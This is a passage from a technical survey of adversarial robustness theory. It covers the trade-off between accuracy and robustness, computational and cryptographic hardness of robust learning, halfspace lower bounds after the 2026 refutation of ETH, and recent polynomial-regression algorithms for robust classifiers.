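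An adversary who can shift each feature by up to 0.06 can't disguise the first feature, but can move the average of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03 or the reverse. The attacked input then looks exactly like an unattacked input of the other class whose first feature is wrong. An accurate classifier relies on the weak features when they disagree with the first, so it gives the wrong label.

Inputs with a correct first feature are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, so a classifier's robust accuracy is at most 19 times its ordinary error rate. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, whereas one that uses only the first feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a learner that knows the distribution.

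Yang and colleagues reply that this distribution lacks the separation they found in images. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the two classes overlap, and the attack has to be at least as large as the distance between a weak feature's averages in the two classes. When classes are at least 2r apart, a single classifier has both perfect ordinary accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r, so robustness does not require giving up accuracy.

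They blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy in practice, and their experiments offer some support. On SVHN, they added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to a robust training method called TRADES. In one setting, this raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy under a PGD attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Both can therefore improve together, at least from where those networks started. But the best ordinarily trained network reached 96.7% ordinary accuracy, so the experiments didn't remove the trade-off.

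The disagreement is about whether real classes overlap at the attack radius. In the example, the classes do overlap, so no classifier can avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If classes of photographs don't overlap in this way, the trade-off results from how classifiers are trained.

### From a separated dataset to a separated population

Separation in a finite dataset proves that a robust labelling of those particular examples exists. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives the exact condition for a given classifier: its robust risk on the sample is at most δ if and only if it assigns the right label to every point within the attack radius for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the examples. This condition doesn't depend on volume, because a finite set of points has zero volume.

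In CIFAR-10, none of the 10,000 test images was closer than 0.220 to any image with a different label among the 50,000 training images. If the test images are a random sample, then with 95% confidence fewer than 0.03% of new images would be that close to a training image with a different label.

Separation of the training set is much weaker than separation of the population, which also includes images outside that set. The smallest distance between classes never increases as a dataset grows, and in high dimensions it can stay large in any dataset of practical size even if the classes touch in the population.

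The sphere in 500 dimensions shows how misleading a sample can be. Suppose its northern half has label 1 and its southern half label 0. When Gilmer and colleagues drew 10,000 random points from such a sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. Whatever their labels, these points would pass the separation test for any attack radius up to 0.62, and the matching bound would be zero.

In the population, however, 97% of the points lie within 0.1 of the equator. Each has a mirror image on the other side with the opposite label, and an adversary with a radius of 0.1 can move both to the same point between them. Every classifier fails on at least one point of each pair, so the lowest possible robust risk is about 49%, even though the sample looked safe at six times this radius.

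Photographs are unlikely to behave this badly. The distance measurements don't establish this, but people don't notice such small changes, which suggests that there is a rule that labels most pictures robustly. This reasoning is weaker for larger radii, ambiguous pictures and tasks such as identifying an image's generator, where people may have no reliable rule. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that curated benchmarks contain few dogs that look like cats and may give a false sense of security.

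Separation in the population wouldn't be enough to make the learnability theorems useful. They require a hypothesis class H of modest VC dimension that contains a robust classifier, or at least one with low robust risk. The nearest-class rule is defined by the complete set of possible images in each class, and its existence doesn't limit how complex a hypothesis class must be to contain it.

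## Is finding a robust classifier computationally harder than finding an accurate one?

Finding a robust classifier is exponentially harder than finding an accurate one for some tasks. Researchers have constructed classification problems where a simple program learns an accurate classifier and a modest sample is enough to identify a robust one, but no program can find the robust one in time polynomial in the size of its input. These problems are artificial, and nobody has proved anything similar for photographs. Lower bounds on running time also exist for halfspaces, a more natural class, but two of the main ones rest on assumptions that were shown to be false in October 2026.

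### Learning from averages alone

It is hard to prove that no program can solve a problem quickly, so in their first paper of 2018, Bubeck and colleagues limited how the learner can use its data. They used the statistical query model, in which the learner never sees individual examples. Instead, it chooses a function h with values between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of one pixel, and receives the average of h over each class, to within an error of τ.

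A learner with real data can answer T such queries, each with an error of at most τ, from about T/τ² examples. For 1,000 queries and an error of at most 0.01, that is about ten million examples. Many standard methods, including stochastic gradient descent, fit this model.

The hard task starts from pairs of distributions that are clearly different but share many averages. The example below shows a simple pair, where t is a value drawn from either distribution.

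| Distribution | Values (probabilities) | Average of t | Of t² | Of t³ | Of t⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 (1/2), 1 (1/2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | −√3 (1/6), 0 (2/3), √3 (1/6) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Standard Gaussian | any number | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Every value from A is at least 0.73 away from every value from B, but the first three averages are the same for A, B and a Gaussian. Distributions with more values can match the Gaussian on more averages. If two distributions match it on the first q, their values can still be about 1/√q apart.

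Bubeck and colleagues hide this difference in a space with n coordinates. They choose k perpendicular directions at random. Along each, inputs with label 0 follow A and inputs with label 1 follow B, with a slight blur. In all other directions, both classes are Gaussian noise. With the pair in the table, no blur and k = 100, inputs from different classes are at least 7.3 apart. Anyone who knew the 100 directions could classify the inputs correctly under every attack of Euclidean length up to 3.6.

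A learner that doesn't know the hidden directions has little information for finding them, because both classes look Gaussian in most directions, and even in a hidden direction their simple averages agree. A query is informative only if it is aligned with the hidden directions, and there are exponentially many candidate sets of directions, all nearly perpendicular to one another. Bubeck and colleagues proved that the learner needs a number of queries exponential in a power of n, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

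At this point, an accurate classifier is as hard to find as a robust one. The last step adds a coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier that uses this coordinate is accurate and easy to learn. But an adversary who can move inputs by slightly more than ρ can erase the difference, so learning a robust classifier still requires finding the hidden directions.

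The obstacle is computation time, not a shortage of data. The logarithm of the number of candidates is at most of order n, so on the order of n examples are enough for RERM to identify a good candidate if it tries every one. The classifier it finds can withstand attacks of any chosen constant size, far larger than ρ.

The lower bound covers only statistical-query algorithms, so it doesn't apply to methods that compare individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. Learning a parity function also takes exponentially many statistical queries, but an algorithm that sees the individual examples can learn it quickly by solving a system of linear equations. In 2018, linear systems over finite fields were the only problems known to have this kind of shortcut. Because their task uses real numbers, Bubeck and colleagues believed it was hard for every algorithm, but they could not prove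 it.

### A generator with a secret key

Later that year, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaced the restriction on the learner with an assumption from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random string.

Suppose the generator turns 500 bits into 1,000. Inputs labeled 0 are random strings, and inputs labeled 1 are the generator's outputs. There are at most 2^500 outputs among 2^1000 strings, so at most about one random string in two billion is within 100 bit flips of an output. A classifier that checks whether a string is within 50 flips of an output is therefore almost perfectly robust to 50 flips. But no efficient program can compute this classifier, or any other that does noticeably better than guessing.

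To obtain a robust classifier that is easy to run but hard to find, they used a generator with a secret key, the Blum–Blum–Shub generator. It works with remainders after division by the product of two large primes. Starting from a perfect square, it repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and it outputs 0 for each even number and 1 for each odd one. With the primes 7 and 11, the numbers 4, 9, 25 and 16 give the bits 0, 1, 1 and 0. (The square of 9 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 77.)

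Each input with label 1 contains the starting point as well as the bits, so anyone who knows the two primes can check whether the bits match the starting point. Without the primes, distinguishing these bits from random ones is hard under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that no efficient program can recognise which remainders are squares. As before, an extra bit that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy, but an adversary who can change this bit defeats every efficient learner.

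*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) identifies a weakness in this construction. The key works only on an intact string, so after an attack the classifier must try every way of undoing the flips. For a 1,000-bit string, there are about 170 million possibilities with up to three flips and about 10^85 with up to 50. The known efficient classifier can therefore handle only a constant number of flips.

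### Stronger separations from error-correcting codes

Degwekar and colleagues fixed this with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy to recover it after some of its bits change. Their task also uses a pseudorandom function F, which assigns each string x a bit that no efficient program can predict without a secret key.

1. For label 0, encode x together with the bit F(x).
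2. For label 1, encode x together with the opposite bit.
3. In both cases, put the label itself in front as an extra bit.

An ordinary learner reads the extra bit. If the adversary erases that bit, the learner has to predict F, which it can't do. A classifier with the key decodes the string, recovers x and checks the bit against F(x). This works even if the adversary flips an eighth of all the bits. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and this is the minimal assumption in cryptography.

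Degwekar and colleagues also replaced F with a function that no efficient program can compute noticeably better than by guessing. The resulting task has no efficient robust classifier, although an inefficient one exists. This version needs no cryptographic assumption.

Another of their tasks has no bit that reveals the label. Inputs with label 0 are the codewords of a random linear code, which are the solutions of a system of linear equations over bits. Inputs with label 1 are codewords with every bit flipped. Linear algebra makes ordinary learning easy, and the learner can also generate new examples of both classes.

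If the adversary flips some bits at random, a few of the learner's equations are wrong. Solving such equations is called learning parity with noise (LPN), and cryptographers believe it is hard. For codewords of 10,000 bits, a classifier with unlimited time can withstand about 1,000 flips. A classifier with a secret key can run efficiently but withstands only about ten. A variant uses numbers modulo a large prime instead of bits and relies on a related problem, learning with errors (LWE).

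### Would a natural hard task yield cryptography?

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse. If a task has an efficient robust classifier that no efficient learner can find, then one-way functions exist, and the task can be used to build secret-key encryption. If the task also has certain natural properties, it can be used to build a weak form of public-key encryption.

The proof compares the distributions of the two classes after an attack. They must still be very different because a robust classifier exists, but no efficient program can tell them apart because no efficient learner can find such a classifier. A known theorem gives a one-way function from any two such distributions, provided an efficient program can sample from them.

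Degwekar and colleagues would be very surprised if classifying images led to public-key encryption. They therefore suggest an optimistic interpretation, that natural tasks with robust classifiers also have efficient learners that nobody has discovered yet.

This is a weak reason for hope. Most cryptographers already believe that one-way functions exist, and a hard natural task would be consistent with that belief. The converse also uses a strict definition of hardness, which requires a single efficient attack, chosen in advance, to make every efficient learner do no better than guessing. Attacks on real networks are usually tailored to the network, so the converse might not apply to a task on which every learned classifier fails against an attack tailored to that classifier.

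Image classification doesn't closely resemble the constructed tasks, where efficient learners do no better than chance under attack. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks do far better under attack than guessing, which is right 10% of the time. Something other than a hidden key must account for at least part of their remaining errors. Bubeck and colleagues called a hardness result for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and noted that there is no agreed definition of a natural distribution of images.

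### Robust halfspaces on noisy data

For halfspaces, which contain no planted secret, efficient algorithms can find a perfectly robust classifier if one exists. The problem becomes hard in the agnostic setting, where exactly matching the best halfspace is intractable even without an adversary.

*Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) therefore allows the learner's error to be up to a constant, such as 1.01, times the lowest robust risk of any halfspace. Inputs have Euclidean length at most 1, and the attack radius is r. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies attacks that can change each coordinate by only a limited amount. The table omits factors polynomial in 1/ε and, in the first row, in the number of coordinates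 n.

| Attack | Time of their proper learner | Time that no proper learner can beat | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (2019) | 2^(1/r²), up to logarithms in the exponent | 2^((1/r)^(2−c)) for any constant c > 0 | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| Per coordinate (2020) | n^(O(1/r²)) | n to any power that grows more slowly than 1/r² | Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis |

Ignoring constants, for r = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the first learner takes about 10^30 steps and the second about 10^349. A smaller radius makes the task harder, because the learner then competes with halfspaces that pass closer to the data.

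The 2020 algorithm gives an online learner one training example at a time, chosen at random from those that the current halfspace does not classify robustly. If the algorithm never picks a noisy example, the learner needs at most M corrections. The algorithm repeats this process about 2^(O(M)) times so that one run is likely to avoid all the noise, and these repetitions account for the running times above. M is of order 1/r² for Euclidean attacks, which gives 2^(O(1/r²)), and log(n)/r² for attacks on each coordinate, which gives n^(O(1/r²)). The output has to be robust only at a slightly smaller radius, such as 0.9r.

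The lower bounds apply only to proper learners. For Euclidean attacks, known improper learners take about 2^(1/r) steps, which is roughly a thousand for r = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the number of examples they need is also exponential in 1/r.

Neither bound shows that robustness makes learning harder. The 2019 bound holds even for learners whose output only has to be accurate on unattacked inputs, as long as the benchmark is the best robust halfspace. Robustness does make proper learning harder for a slightly richer class, classifiers that compare a quadratic polynomial with a cut-off. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite a 2019 proof that robust proper learning of these classifiers is hard even in the realizable setting, where ordinary proper learning is easy because it only requires solving linear inequalities in the polynomial's coefficients.

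### How a fast learner would solve a logic puzzle

To prove the 2019 bounds, Diakonikolas and colleagues turn other hard problems into learning problems. One such problem is finding a clique, a group of k people in a social network who are all friends with each other. Each of the n people gets a coordinate, and the intended halfspace has weight 1/√k for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. For every two people who aren't friends, the data include an input with the value 1/√2 in their two coordinates. If k = 100, the weighted sum for this input is 0.07 when the group contains one of the two people and 0.14 when it contains both. A cut-off between these values rules out groups containing two people who aren't friends, and it leaves a margin of order 1/√k.

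The bound for approximate learning starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether N variables can be set to true or false to make every clause of a formula true, where each clause has three terms, as in "a or b or not c". The reduction needs a version with a gap, in which either all clauses can be true at once or at most 90% of them can. The number of selected items is now N, so r is of order 1/√N. A learner that took 2^((1/r)^1.99) steps would therefore solve the gap problem in about 2^(N^0.995) steps.

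The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, implies that this is impossible. Under ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cN) steps for some constant c > 0. Under the gap version, the same bound holds for some fixed gap. Because learners use random samples, the halfspace bounds assume that both hypotheses also hold for randomised algorithms.

### The refutation of October 2026

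On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that solves 3-SAT in

2^(O(N log log N / √(log N)))

steps, up to polynomial factors. The exponent grows more slowly than any constant multiple of N, so ETH is false. An internal Claude model independently found another such algorithm, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents. Both refutations come with proofs in the Lean language, which a computer can check.

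The gap hypothesis is false as well, because an algorithm that decides exactly whether a formula is satisfiable also solves the gap problem. The randomised versions are false too, since a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomised one.

The theorems about halfspaces are still valid, but their assumption is now known to be false, so they no longer rule out any learner. The bounds themselves could still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out about the consequences of ETH in general. The refutation also doesn't automatically provide a faster learner. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that it speeds up problems that translate into 3-SAT with little growth in the number of variables. It doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, for instance, because the translation needs too many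 variables. A faster halfspace learner would need a suitable translation.

OpenAI's new algorithm also has no practical effect on 3-SAT. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Some other bounds in the 2019 paper do not depend on ETH. One concerns learners that must match the best robust halfspace with no extra factor. If such a learner ran in time equal to any function of 1/r times a polynomial in n and 1/ε, it would give a similarly fast search for cliques of size k, which most researchers consider unlikely. Another bound holds if randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, and it rules out polynomial-time learners even for some approximation factors that grow as r shrinks. According to *Uneasy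 Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, a December 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, P versus NP was still open and nobody knew how to find a large clique significantly faster than by trying all groups.

### Can a weaker assumption restore the bounds?

For the 2019 bound, the answer appears to be yes. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 and shows that it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(N^(1−c)) steps for any constant c > 0. The hypothesis allows an exponent of N/log N but not N^0.99, so the new algorithms are consistent with it. Pasin Manurangsi, a co-author of both halfspace papers, proposed an equivalent hypothesis the day after OpenAI's announcement.

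The proof of the 2019 bound, as Diakonikolas and colleagues outline it, needs only a lower bound of this weaker kind for the gap problem. Brunner and colleagues derive such a bound from the Satisfiability Hypothesis and extend their results to randomised algorithms. A learner that took 2^((1/r)^1.99) steps would therefore still contradict a plausible hypothesis. This result is almost as strong as the original, because the original exponent was also below 2.

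A still weaker assumption would not be enough. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) suggests assuming only that, for some constant a < 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(N^a) steps. The same reduction would then give a bound of at best 2^((1/r)^(2a)). If a were 1/2, this would be about 2^(1/r), and the gap between proper and improper learners would disappear.

The 2020 bound is harder to restore because it excludes every exponent of n that grows more slowly than 1/r². The Satisfiability Hypothesis is too coarse to detect savings smaller than a fixed power. A closer match is Szeider's hypothesis that no algorithm taking 2^(o(k log k)) steps can find a clique with one vertex from each row of a k × k grid of vertices. Here o(k log k) means anything that grows more slowly than k log k. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, reports that the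 hypothesis also rules out finding a clique of size k among n vertices in F(k)·n^(o(k)) steps, for any computable function F.

With k of order 1/r², this has the same form as the 2020 bound. Combined with the 2019 clique reduction, it would give a similar bound for Euclidean attacks and learners that must match the best robust halfspace exactly. But the 2020 theorem covers learners that may be worse by a factor of 1.5, which requires hardness of a gap problem: distinguishing a graph with a clique from one that has nothing close to a clique. The hypothesis concerns exact cliques and doesn't directly cover this problem. Restoring the 2020 bound would require either a proof that the hypothesis makes the gap problem hard or a new hypothesis about the gap problem.

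### Which cryptographic assumptions still stand?

The refutation of ETH doesn't affect the cryptographic separations, which rely only on the assumption that certain problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The new algorithms for 3-SAT are far from polynomial-time.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which relies on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Only one of the assumptions behind the separations concerns lattices.

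| Task | Assumption | Lattice problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Blum–Blum–Shub strings | Quadratic residuosity | No |
| Encoded pseudorandom function | One-way functions exist | No |
| Codewords made of bits | Learning parity with noise | No |
| Codewords modulo a large prime | Learning with errors | Yes |

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) describes the main finding as a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices that takes slightly more than polynomial time. Degwekar and colleagues use a random matrix without such structure, so the algorithm doesn't directly apply to their LWE task, but the review group expects the attack to improve. If it were extended to unstructured lattices, the LWE task would no longer be hard for a quantum learner, but the tasks based on one-way functions and LPN would be unaffected. Quadratic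 residuosity has been vulnerable to quantum computers since 1994, when Peter Shor found a fast quantum algorithm for factoring.

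## When can a robust classifier be learned efficiently?

Algorithms can efficiently learn robust halfspaces on any data if the labels are correct or wrong only at random. When labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways, efficient learning requires an assumption about the inputs, for example that they follow a Gaussian distribution. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that under such assumptions, learning a robust classifier can take about as long as learning an accurate one. However, the running time is polynomial only for a fixed accuracy, and the exponents are huge.

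### Halfspaces with correct labels

Suppose labels are 1 or −1 and some halfspace withstands every attack on every training example. A weight vector w describes such a halfspace if y(w·z) > 0 for every example (x, y) and every z in U(x). There are usually infinitely many of these inequalities, but each is linear in w, so the solutions form a convex set. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) uses the ellipsoid method to find a solution.

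1. Start with an ellipsoid that is large enough to contain a solution, and let w be its centre.
2. Search all training examples for an allowed perturbation z that w mislabels. If there is none, return w.
3. Otherwise, every solution satisfies the inequality for z but w does not. Use this inequality to discard at least half of the ellipsoid.
4. Enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and repeat from step 2 with its centre.

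The method takes on the order of n²b rounds for n weights, where b is the number of bits needed to write down the numbers involved. An attack does not change the VC dimension of halfspaces, so on the order of n examples are enough for the result to hold on new inputs.

Step 2 needs an attack that finds an adversarial example whenever one exists. Montasser and colleagues build one from a separation oracle for U. Given x and z, the oracle either confirms that z is in U(x) or returns a hyperplane with z on one side and all of U(x) on the other. When U limits the change to each pixel to at most r, the oracle only has to compare pixel values, since any pixel that differs by more than r provides the hyperplane. U(x) need not be convex, because a halfspace that labels all of U(x) correctly also labels every weighted average of its points correctly.

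They also proved a partial converse. Any program that can efficiently tell whether a halfspace withstands every attack on x can be turned into an approximate separation oracle. So without such an oracle, a learner can't even evaluate a halfspace's robust loss efficiently.

The result extends to halfspaces over features φ(x) instead of raw inputs, such as the last layer of a deep network with two labels. The oracle must then separate points from the convex hull of φ(U(x)), which contains every feature vector an attack can produce and all weighted averages of those vectors. Nobody has an efficient oracle of this kind for deep network features.

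### Labels flipped at random

If each label is flipped independently with probability η < 1/2, there may no longer be a halfspace that fits the sample. A common remedy is to minimise the hinge loss, which is 1 − s/r when s < r and 0 otherwise, where s is an example's distance from the boundary, negative if the example is on the wrong side. But an example with a flipped label can have a large loss if it is far from the boundary, so a few such examples can shift the boundary away from the correct one.

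Montasser and colleagues use a loss with two slopes instead:

- (1 − λ)(1 − s/r) if s ≤ r
- λ(1 − s/r) if s > r.

If an input is well beyond r on the correct side, moving it one unit further out lowers the loss by λ/r when its label is right (probability 1 − η) and raises it by (1 − λ)/r when its label was flipped (probability η). When λ = η, these changes cancel on average, so distant inputs no longer affect the boundary's position. The algorithm sets λ slightly above η.

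The loss is convex, so gradient methods can minimise it. If inputs have norm at most 1 and the true halfspace withstands attacks of radius r, the learner's robust risk is at most η + ε against attacks of any radius up to a constant fraction of r, such as 0.9r. The running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε, 1/r and 1/(1 − 2η). No learner can achieve a risk below η, because the labels of new examples are flipped too. The guarantee holds for attacks in every ℓ_p norm with p ≥ 1.

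Real label errors are rarely spread this evenly, since people mislabel ambiguous pictures more often than clear ones. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) notes that when the inputs are Gaussian, polynomial regression can efficiently come close to the accuracy of the best halfspace, even if errors can fall anywhere.

### Why polynomial regression can return a fragile classifier

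Polynomial regression fits a polynomial P of limited degree by minimising the average of |P(x) − y|, where the labels y are 0 or 1. It then picks a threshold t between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 when P(x) ≥ t. If P(x) = 0.8 and the true label is 1, a random threshold gives the wrong label with probability 0.2, which equals |P(x) − y|. A small average loss therefore gives a small error rate.

When inputs have n standard Gaussian coordinates, the method learns a classifier whose error rate is within ε of the best halfspace's, in time n^(Õ(1/ε²)), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Few Gaussian inputs lie near a halfspace's boundary, so a polynomial of moderate degree can approximate the halfspace well. The robustness of halfspaces therefore makes them easy to learn, but the learned classifier need not be robust.

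A classifier's boundary volume is the probability that a random input lies within Euclidean distance r of a point that the classifier labels differently. Its robust risk is at most its error rate plus its boundary volume. For a halfspace through the origin, the boundary volume on Gaussian data is at most 0.8r, or 0.8% at r = 0.01.

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) contrasts this with the sign of a product of 1/ε² coordinates. For ε = 0.1, the product is a polynomial of degree 100, and its sign changes whenever one of the 100 coordinates crosses zero. At r = 0.01, about 55% of inputs have at least one of these coordinates within 0.01 of zero, so the boundary volume is about 55%.

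Regression would not return this polynomial if a halfspace fitted the data well, but the example shows that a low degree doesn't guarantee robustness. Regression controls only the average error, so its output can agree with a good halfspace almost everywhere and still mislabel small regions close to many inputs.

A proper learner would avoid the problem because it would output a halfspace. For Gaussian data, the best proper learner Lange and Vasilyan cite takes n^(O(1/ε⁴)) steps. For the broader family of distributions they study, no proper learner was known to run in less than exponential time.

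### Repairing the polynomial for halfspaces

Lange and Vasilyan keep polynomial regression and add steps that remove the fragility. They assume that the inputs follow a log-concave distribution (the logarithm of its density is concave) with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. A uniform distribution on a suitably scaled cube meets these conditions.

The algorithm first adds constraints to the regression. One limits the noise sensitivity, which is the probability that Gaussian noise with standard deviation 10r in every coordinate changes an input's label. Another limits the share of isolated inputs, which are those whose noisy copies mostly get a different label from the input itself. A convex program can handle constraints on these quantities because they are defined using random noise, unlike the worst-case boundary volume.

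Once the polynomial has been rounded to a classifier, a local corrector estimates how often noise changes each input's label, and flips the label if this happens too often. This is a form of randomized smoothing. Suppose the cut-off for flipping is 80%, and fewer than 10% of the noisy copies of x get a different label from x. For any z within r of x, the noisy copies of z have nearly the same distribution as those of x, with probabilities that differ by at most 4 percentage points.

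- If z has a different label from x, more than 86% of its copies disagree with it, and the corrector flips it.
- If z has the same label as x, fewer than 14% of its copies disagree with it, and the corrector leaves it alone.

If the average noise sensitivity is of order r, then for all but a fraction of order r of the inputs x, every point within r of x gets the same label as x.

Rounding with a random threshold gives low error, low noise sensitivity and few isolated inputs on average, but perhaps no single threshold achieves all three. A weighted mixture of four thresholds can achieve them together. To turn this mixture into an ordinary classifier, Lange and Vasilyan divide the space into four parallel slabs whose probabilities equal the weights, and use one threshold in each.

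The learned classifier has an error rate within O(ε) of the best halfspace's and a boundary volume of order r + ε. The running time is n^(Õ(1/ε²)), the same as for regression without robustness. However, the theorem requires ε to be at least n^(−1/7), so it covers ε = 0.1 only when there are at least ten million coordinates.

Lange and Vasilyan also show that users could check the robustness of such a classifier without trusting whoever trained it. If randomness does not make efficient algorithms more powerful (P = BPP), there is an efficient verifier that never approves an input whose label an attack can change. For classifiers produced by their algorithm, the verifier approves all but an O(r + ε) fraction of inputs.

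The corrector does not work for much broader classes. Suppose the region labelled 1 is a thin band between two parallel planes r/100 apart. Noise moves almost every point in the band outside it, so the corrected classifier gives every input the same label. This adds error proportional to r, which can be far more than ε.

### The boundary profile

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, removed the restriction to halfspaces in November 2026, for Gaussian data. They say that a classifier has boundary profile K ≥ 1 if its boundary volume is at most Kr at every radius r > 0. A halfspace through the origin has profile 1. Let opt_K be the lowest error rate of any classifier with profile at most K. For any r up to 1/K, their algorithm returns a classifier h with

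boundary volume of h ≤ O(Kr)

error rate of h ≤ opt_K + ε

in time n^(Õ(K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴)).

Unlike the 2025 bound, this limit on the boundary volume does not depend on ε, so it keeps shrinking as r shrinks even when ε is fixed. If Kr is at most of order ε, the exponent reduces to K²/ε². This matches, up to logarithmic factors, a lower bound for every statistical-query algorithm that competes with the same classifiers on accuracy alone, so requiring robustness in this range adds almost nothing to the known complexity of learning.

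Setting ε = Kr gives a robust risk of at most opt_K + O(Kr) in time n^(Õ(1/r²)). A classifier's robust risk is never below its error rate, so this risk is also within O(Kr) of the lowest robust risk in the class.

Many geometric classes have a small profile. For intersections of m halfspaces, K is only of order √(log m), because faces near the centre cut one another off and few inputs lie near faces that are far out. The general time bound for this class is n^(Õ(log m/ε⁴)). For arbitrary convex sets, K can grow like n^(1/4), which puts √n in the exponent of the time bound. Statistical-query algorithms need time exponential in √n to learn convex sets, even without robustness.

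### An extra coordinate that certifies the range

Limiting how much the polynomial P varies near a typical input would make polynomial regression more robust. With a random threshold t, an input x is open to attack only if t lies between the minimum and maximum of P within distance r of x. The expected boundary volume is therefore at most the average gap between that minimum and maximum, but computing this gap is NP-hard. Limiting the steepness of P everywhere would be easy to enforce, but it would ruin accuracy because P has to rise sharply at the boundary.

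Lange and colleagues instead learn a polynomial Q(x, a) with an extra coordinate a. The slice Q(x, 0) makes the predictions. For positive a, Q(x, a) should be an upper bound on the predictions within distance a of x, and Q(x, −a) a lower bound. The training data show only which side of the boundary an input is on, not how far away the boundary is. The missing information comes from a constraint on the gradient:

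‖∇ₓQ(x, a)‖₂ ≤ ∂Q/∂a.

It means that increasing a raises Q at least as fast as moving x in any direction can lower it. To see why this gives valid bounds, take any z within r of x and follow the straight line from (x, r) to (z, 0). Along the way, a falls by r while x moves a distance of at most r. The fall in a lowers Q by at least as much as the movement of x can raise it, so Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r). The same argument from (x, −r) gives

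Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(z, 0) ≤ Q(x, r).

For a halfspace, a suitable function is Q(x, a) = S(w·x + a), where w has length 1 and S is a smooth step from 0 to 1. Both sides of the gradient constraint equal the slope of S. The interval from S(w·x − r) to S(w·x + r) is exactly the range of predictions at points within distance r of x. The average width of this interval on Gaussian data is at most 0.8r, however steep the step is.

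The learner therefore minimises the average of |Q(x, 0) − y|, subject to the gradient constraint and a limit of order Kr on the average of Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r). The objective and both constraints are convex in the coefficients of Q, so standard methods can solve the problem.

An exact gradient constraint might exclude every accurate polynomial, so the algorithm allows a tiny average violation and then smooths Q with Gaussian noise. Smoothing spreads each local violation over nearby inputs, so the tiny average becomes a bound at nearly every input. The bounds, widened by r on each side, then hold for all but a fraction Kr/4 of inputs.

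The smoothing also explains the running time. Noise of standard deviation σ adds an error of order Kσ, so σ can be at most of order ε/K. A polynomial of degree about 1/σ², or K²/ε², can approximate a function smoothed at this scale. Keeping the violation small enough for larger attacks requires a further r²/σ⁴, which gives the second term in the exponent.

Three thresholds are enough for the final step because only the error rate and the boundary volume must be low at the same time. The algorithm divides the space into parallel strips and assigns one of the thresholds to each. A necklace-splitting theorem guarantees that 24 cuts are enough to give each threshold its proper share of the errors and of the inputs open to attack.

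Lange and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed both the extra coordinate and this way of dividing the space. They also used GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to develop and check arguments.

### How far is this from practice?

The number of coefficients alone rules out using the polynomial in most applications. The table assumes K = 1 and a degree of 1/ε², leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Accuracy ε | Degree | Coefficients with 10 features | Coefficients with 3,072 features |
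|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 700,000 | 6 × 10^30 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 5 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^191 |

The degree in the proof is more than 100 times larger. Only the top left entry looks manageable, and it allows an error rate 30 percentage points above the best. A better analysis could reduce the constants, but the statistical-query lower bound suggests that the dependence on ε is unavoidable for learners that must match the best classifier in such a broad class.

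The constant in the boundary volume matters too. Each of the 24 cuts can add 0.8r to the volume, for a total of about 19r. At r = 0.01, the cuts alone could leave about 19% of inputs open to attack.

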